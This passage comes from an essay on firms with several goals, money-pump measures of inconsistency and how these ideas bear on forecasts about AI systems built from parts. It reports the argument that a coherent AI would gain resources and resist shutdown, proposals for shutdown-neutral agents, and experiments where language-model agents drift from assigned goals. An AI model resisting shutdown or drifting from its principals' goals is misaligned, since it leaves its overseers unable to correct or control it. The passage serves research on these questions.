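| Sum | 0.78 |

With everything else equal, 100 extra units of sales raised the next target by about 131 units, while a previous target 100 units higher lowered it by about 21. Sinha and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the weights add up to 1. The weight on the industry comparison was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They call the weight on sales significant but print a *p*-value of 0.10, which would be weak evidence. The separate weights on sales and the industry are also uncertain because the game gave no figures for individual competitors, so the industry comparison was the firm's own sales multiplied by the growth of the market. A model with separate benchmarks for the firm's own past and for the industry, and different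 effects above and below each, fitted the data better than Cyert and March's formula.

Sinha and colleagues report that earlier studies of real targets also had conflicting results. In the branches of a large bank, old targets influenced new ones the most. At a carmaker, the main influence depended on whether performance had reached the target.

A priority ranking with permanently fixed targets therefore looks unrealistic for firms like these, but it is less clear that their preferences change with their targets. In the game, a firm went bankrupt if it missed its target badly once or slightly several times, which gave a team good reason to lower a target that had proved too high. But a low target also limited research, because the research budget couldn't exceed 3% of the target. Even a team that only ever wanted to survive and sell batteries would have adjusted its target every year. To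 show that preferences had changed, we would need a firm that faced the same two projects twice from the same position and chose differently, like the firm before and after the recession, and neither study looks for such a case.

### Students who run monopolies

In the laboratory, researchers can watch people set goals as well as pursue them. *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) compares Selten's theory with how subjects behaved in the fifty-period monopoly task. Subjects could use a planning tool to check whether any set of aspiration levels was feasible for the coming period. The way they changed their aspiration levels agreed strongly with the theory's basic principles, though Selten's one-page summary doesn't give the number of subjects or the rate of agreement.

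Subjects with at least median success changed their goals less often than the others, and sticking to the same goals was strongly correlated with success. The correlation doesn't prove that persistence causes success, because someone whose profits are good has little reason to look for new goals.

Many subjects reached a point where their aspirations hardly changed for several periods. Some of them then departed from the theory to find a more profitable resting point. To do that, they had to compare whole sets of goal levels by the profit they brought. Selten's decision-maker can't make that comparison between (8, 8) and (11, 5). These subjects seem to have kept total profit as a single objective, even if they used other goals from period to period.

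Rosenfeld and Kraus asked computer science students to write programs for two tasks, and three judges classified the strategies. One task was to search for a cheap television. The other was to set a product's price and quality as a monopolist for fifty periods.

| | Television search | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 41 | 57 |
| Programs with elements of Selten's theory | About 73% | About 77% |
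| Average result | Cost about 5% above that of the best policy | Profit about 32% below that of the best policy |

The percentages in the middle row overstate the theory's success. In the television task, the typical program bought at once if the price was low enough, and otherwise visited a set number of shops and took the cheapest offer. Rosenfeld and Kraus count this as lowering an aspiration, but the shopper still has only one goal, to spend as little as possible. In the monopoly task, about half of the programs that fitted the theory searched for a good value of one variable and set the other by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus label trivial. If those programs are not counted as fitting the theory, the share falls from 77% to about 39%.

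Only about 5 of the 57 monopoly programs went back and forth between price and quality. Most programs that searched for both settled one first, usually price, and then the other. Price and quality were also just means to profit, so even the programs that alternated don't show that a person has several final goals with no rate of exchange between them.

The students' losses do little to show whether a trader could exploit them. A program that buys any television priced below 850 has too high a limit and spends more than necessary on average, but it applies the same limit in every shop and never reverses a choice.

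### Putting a price on inconsistency

In 2011, the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a way to measure the loss from reversed choices. Their money-pump index measures how much money a trader could have extracted from a household, as a share of the household's spending, based on its purchases at different prices.

Suppose a household buys fruit in two weeks.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
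|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |

Each week, the household could have had the other week's fruit and saved $2. If it always prefers more fruit to less, no single utility function of apples and pears can explain both purchases. A trader who could buy each basket at the other week's prices would pay $16 in all, and could sell the two baskets to the household for the $20 it actually spent. The index is the trader's gain divided by the household's spending, or 4/20 = 20%. For a longer cycle of purchases, it is

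∑<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* · (*x<sub>k</sub>* − *x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>) / ∑<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* · *x<sub>k</sub>*

where *x<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th purchase, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the list of prices at the time, and the first purchase follows the last. When Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to households' spending on food, they found many inconsistencies, but most of them were not severe.

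A high score doesn't always mean that a household is easy to exploit. If guests who love pears came to stay in the second week, the household had good reason for both purchases. A low score can also mislead, because a household that always faces the same prices can't reveal an inconsistency.

None of the company studies described above calculates a loss of this kind. They record growth, aircraft sales, accidents, ratings and targets. A shift of attention in such data fits both a firm with a fixed utility function and a firm without one. Knowing which offers a firm refused would help to distinguish the two, but company records usually list only the deals it made.

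Aircraft sales come closest to providing a test because each one has a price. Suppose an airline sells an aircraft for $40 million after an accident and buys an identical one for $45 million two years later. It seems to have lost $5 million by changing its mind, but the sale may have kept nervous passengers from leaving in the meantime. An airline with one fixed utility function could have made both deals for that reason.

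## What this implies for forecasts about AI systems built from parts

Forecasts of what an AI system built from parts will do depend partly on whether it will behave as if it had one utility function. In such a system, one language model might plan a task, another carry it out and a third check the result. The system's designers can decide how these parts share control. Unlike outsiders studying a firm, they can also record every choice the system makes.

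### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer, because otherwise it would accept avoidable losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has made similar arguments. People who accept this coherence argument often add that such an AI would try to gain resources and resist shutdown.

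The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the forecast. He went through the theorems that writers on AI usually cite:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent that violates their four conditions will lose anything. Savage's theorem has the same limitation.
- Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. An agent that gives rain a probability of 60% and dry weather 50% will pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. Correcting these probabilities would stop that loss, even if the agent still preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.
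- The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than another strategy in some circumstances and better in none. However, it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

Only money-pump arguments remain, and they rest on assumptions that an agent may not satisfy. Thornley mainly doubts that they show an agent needs complete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences. These theorists require only that someone could fill in the missing comparisons without creating a contradiction. A firm that accepts only changes that improve both profit and market share meets this weaker standard, because ranking plans by the sum of profit and share would fill every gap.

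### Committees whose members have vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom. It never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with, but no utility function over toppings explains why it always prefers what it already has. Wentworth models the agent as a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto a change.

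He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite list of outcomes, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each outcome gets one score per committee member, chosen so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B has the higher score for every member. In the two-goal firm, these scores could be profit and market share.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader may have a utility function, but the market's response to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently, so a utility function over the market's total holdings may not represent its choices.

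### Vetoes and turns

Suppose the firm at (10, 9) has one part that cares about profit and another that cares about share. A rival offers the two trades from the original money pump.

| How the parts decide | From (10, 9) to (7, 10) | From (7, 10) to (10, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each part has a veto | Refuse, because profit falls | Refuse, because share falls |
| The part whose goal is short has control | Accept, because share rises | Accept, because profit rises |
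| The parts add profit and share | Refuse, because the total falls from 19 to 17 | Accept, because the total rises from 17 to 18 |

Only the firm whose parts take turns goes from (10, 9) to (10, 8). A firm with vetoes accepts only trades that leave both goals at least as high as before, so it can't end up worse on either. If a firm adds the goals together instead, every trade it accepts raises the total, so it can't return to an earlier position.

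Whether a trader can exploit an AI system depends more on how its parts share control than on how many there are. Suppose the firm adds a third part that ranks plans by safety, and decides by majority vote among three plans, scored on profit, share and safety: A (3, 2, 1), B (2, 1, 3) and C (1, 3, 2). Two parts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A trader could move the firm from B to A, then to C, then back to B, taking a small amount of each goal at every step, even though no part's preferences change. If each part had a veto, the firm would refuse all these trades.

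### Contracts between the parts

Vetoes can also block changes that every part of a firm prefers. At (8, 8), the share part would veto a move to (11, 7). At (11, 7), the profit part would veto a move to (9, 9). If these are the only moves on offer, a firm that starts at (8, 8) stays there, even though both parts prefer (9, 9).

The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that a capable system wouldn't pass up such gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the parts would sign a contract before any offers arrive. For example, suppose the firm is equally likely to start at (8, 8) or (11, 7), and will be offered a move to (11, 7) and then one to (9, 9). Under the contract, the share part gives up its veto on the first move. The parts then toss a coin, and if it lands heads, the profit part gives up its veto on the second move.

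| Starting position | Result without the contract | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | (8, 8) | (9, 9) | (11, 7) |
| (11, 7) | (11, 7) | (9, 9) | (11, 7) |

Without the contract, the firm has an even chance of ending at (11, 7) or (8, 8). The contract replaces (8, 8) with (9, 9), which raises expected profit from 9.5 to 10 and expected share from 7.5 to 8, so both parts should sign. The profit part would refuse a contract without the coin toss, because the firm would then always end at (9, 9), and a profit of 9 is less than the 9.5 expected with no contract.

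The coin toss also gives the firm a utility function over the three positions. If the coin lands heads, the firm ranks (9, 9) first, then (11, 7), then (8, 8). If it lands tails, (9, 9) and (11, 7) can have the same utility, with (8, 8) below them.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't compare a third option, C, with either. Once no such three options remain, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that a committee will become a single utility maximizer if it keeps taking these gains.

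The argument is an intuitive sketch with several acknowledged weak points. It assumes that the members ignore the future when they vote on a trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. That combination might make sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences in advance. The members may also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there may be no odds that both find attractive.

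Parts that take turns have a more urgent reason to make a deal, because they are losing things they already have. But they could adopt the safeguard for met goals instead. This can protect the until-met firm from money pumps without giving it a utility function of position. So pressure to avoid losses doesn't have to turn every divided system into a utility maximizer.

### How foresight can replace a contract

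Thornley replied that the committee misses (9, 9) because of its veto rule, not because its preferences are incomplete. An agent that knows both offers are coming can move from (8, 8) to (11, 7) and then to (9, 9) without deciding how (11, 7) compares with (8, 8). It can also protect itself as Selten's decision-maker does, by resolving never to accept anything worse than an option it has turned down. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed (9, 9), so it has no reason to change its preferences.

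Wentworth answered that an agent may think about the future and still not know which offers will arrive. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that the offer of (9, 9) will follow, and the agent would accept it, the agent is choosing between (8, 8) for certain and an even chance of (9, 9) or (11, 7). It may have no preference between these, in which case neither choice means passing up something it knew was better.

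Thornley also questioned whether a designer would always gain by filling in the missing preferences of an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose the agent must choose between plan X (12, 8) and plan Y (8, 11). Half the time, choosing Y would lead to an offer of an improved X. The other half, choosing X would lead to an offer of an improved Y. If the agent always chooses the same plan, it misses the improved version of that plan half the time, whichever plan it is. Filling in the preference helps only if one of these situations is more likely than the other.

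Sami Petersen defends Thornley's view with results that apply to decision problems of any size. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows Petersen's rule for planning ahead can't predictably do better, by its own standards, with a different series of choices. It may still lose out by overlooking a possible event, but so could an agent with complete preferences.

A remaining worry is that each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices, until it acts as though its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts that this could happen, though perhaps only after a very long time, and Petersen's results limit how far it can go.

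The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but don't resist shutdown. An agent that has no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown has no reason to give anything up to change the timing. But such an agent may also have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, as Thornley acknowledges.

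### Designs that build in several goals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is usually a single number, but designers can give the program several goals. A method that Zoltán Gábor and colleagues proposed in 1998 resembles the priority ranking with targets. The program estimates how much of each goal an action will eventually bring, counts the first goal only up to a threshold, and uses the next goal to break ties. If a firm needs a total profit of 10 and has already earned 8, the program's description of the situation must include the 8. Otherwise the program will try to earn another 10.

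An agent that combines goals with different discount rates also needs some memory. Silviu Pitis showed in 2023 that a reward based only on the current state and action can't generally combine such goals consistently. Suppose a firm multiplies the value of profit by 0.5 for each year of delay and the value of share by 0.9, and weights them equally today. Its plan for three years from now gives profit a weight of 0.125 and share a weight of 0.729, so share counts almost six times as much. To follow the plan, the firm must remember when it started. Otherwise, it will weight the goals equally again each year and depart from the plan.

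Building an agent from parts can make learning easier. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated agent that had to keep several bodily needs near their set points. One kind learned from a single measure that combined all the needs. The other had a separate module for each need and chose actions by adding the modules' scores. The modular agents explored more without special instructions, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew. Because these agents add their modules' scores, they are closer to a firm that weighs its goals together than to one whose parts take turns.

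*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't maximise its goals. The user chooses several quantities and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. For example, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. At every step, the agent considers only totals it can still achieve, chooses an action, observes the result, and updates what it needs from the remaining steps.

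Suppose the firm wants 20 points of profit and 20 of market share over two years. Each year it can choose a project that brings 12 points of profit and 8 of share, or one that brings 8 of profit and 12 of share. If it chooses the first project this year, it will choose the second next year to reach both totals. The firm considers both goals all along, though an observer might think it had switched from one to the other.

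If the firm has only one year and wants (10, 10), it can meet this aspiration in expectation by tossing a coin between the projects. An expected-utility maximizer would never prefer the toss to both projects, because the toss's expected utility is halfway between theirs. The design therefore deliberately departs from expected utility. A practical weakness is that whichever project the coin selects, the firm won't get 10 points of each.

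Dima and colleagues hope that an agent like this will be less likely to take extreme actions while pursuing a badly chosen objective. When several actions would satisfy the user, the agent can use separate safety criteria to choose among them. Their guarantee assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation can occur twice.

### How consistent language models are

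Researchers have started to measure how well a single utility function fits the choices of language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and estimated a mean utility *μ* and a variance *σ*² for each outcome. In their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

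Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% we would expect from random answers. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

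These results support the coherence forecast, but the test leaves out what causes reversals in the two-goal firm. The models compared outcomes without first having a position or a goal to attend to. A fixed-order firm would also seem consistent if it were at (9, 7) for every question.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports inconsistencies in models' choices that a single ranking with independent random errors can't explain. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one noisy ranking and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed fixed.

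A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to about 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But Gemma's number was about 3.1 on the jokes, so the number isn't fixed for each model. The method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer. Chawla and colleagues don't claim that the models contain separate parts, and they note that comparisons on several dimensions can produce similar inconsistencies.

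An earlier test of ten Llama models, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), also found that a mixture of transitive rankings was the better description in most cases. Only the versions trained to chat or follow instructions violated transitivity.

If a model picked one of its rankings at random for each answer, it would in effect be switching between them. A trader could then repeat an offer until the model picked a ranking that favoured the offer. We don't know whether models would behave this way with real trades, because the models in these studies only compared items.

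In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied mistakes instead of preferences. They divided a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. For example, if the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, all from variance. They measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

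In one study, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models attempted science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy.

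This suggests that long tasks may produce more erratic failures, rather than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But it doesn't show whether a model switches between goals, because an agent that switched by a fixed rule would do the same thing every time it started the same task, and so would have no variance.

### Agents that have to change goals

Researchers have to follow an agent through a task to detect switching. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave language models a simulated investment fund to manage. In one version, the agent's final goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. These instructions are close to the until-met rule.

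Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini often continued to favour profit after only 16. The four models tested were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already owned. Further tests suggested that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the correlations supporting this weren't statistically significant. The agents went wrong by staying with a goal they had already met, not by leaving one too readily as the two-goal firm does.

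*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for newer models. All of them kept to a profit goal through 30 rounds of messages that pushed them towards lower emissions, while GPT-4o mini, the older comparison, did not. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted towards emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had failed to switch back after 32 rounds on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds.

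The other measurements all concern single models, but this hand-off involves a simple system of two. The second model has full control once it takes over, but the first model's recorded actions still influence it. A system can therefore drift from its goal even when the model in control would have kept to that goal on its own. Results varied between environments, and a hospital simulation gave only preliminary evidence that the effect extends beyond investing.

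None of these experiments offers an agent a series of trades that leads back to a worse version of its starting position. A direct test could start a system at (10, 9), offer it a trade to (7, 10) and then one to (10, 8), and repeat this with the same models sharing control in different ways. If models that each pursue one goal behave like the firm's parts, they should lose a point of share when they take turns and nothing when each has a veto. The test should also include an offer of (9.9, 15), since a system with vetoes may avoid the loss only because it refuses almost every trade.
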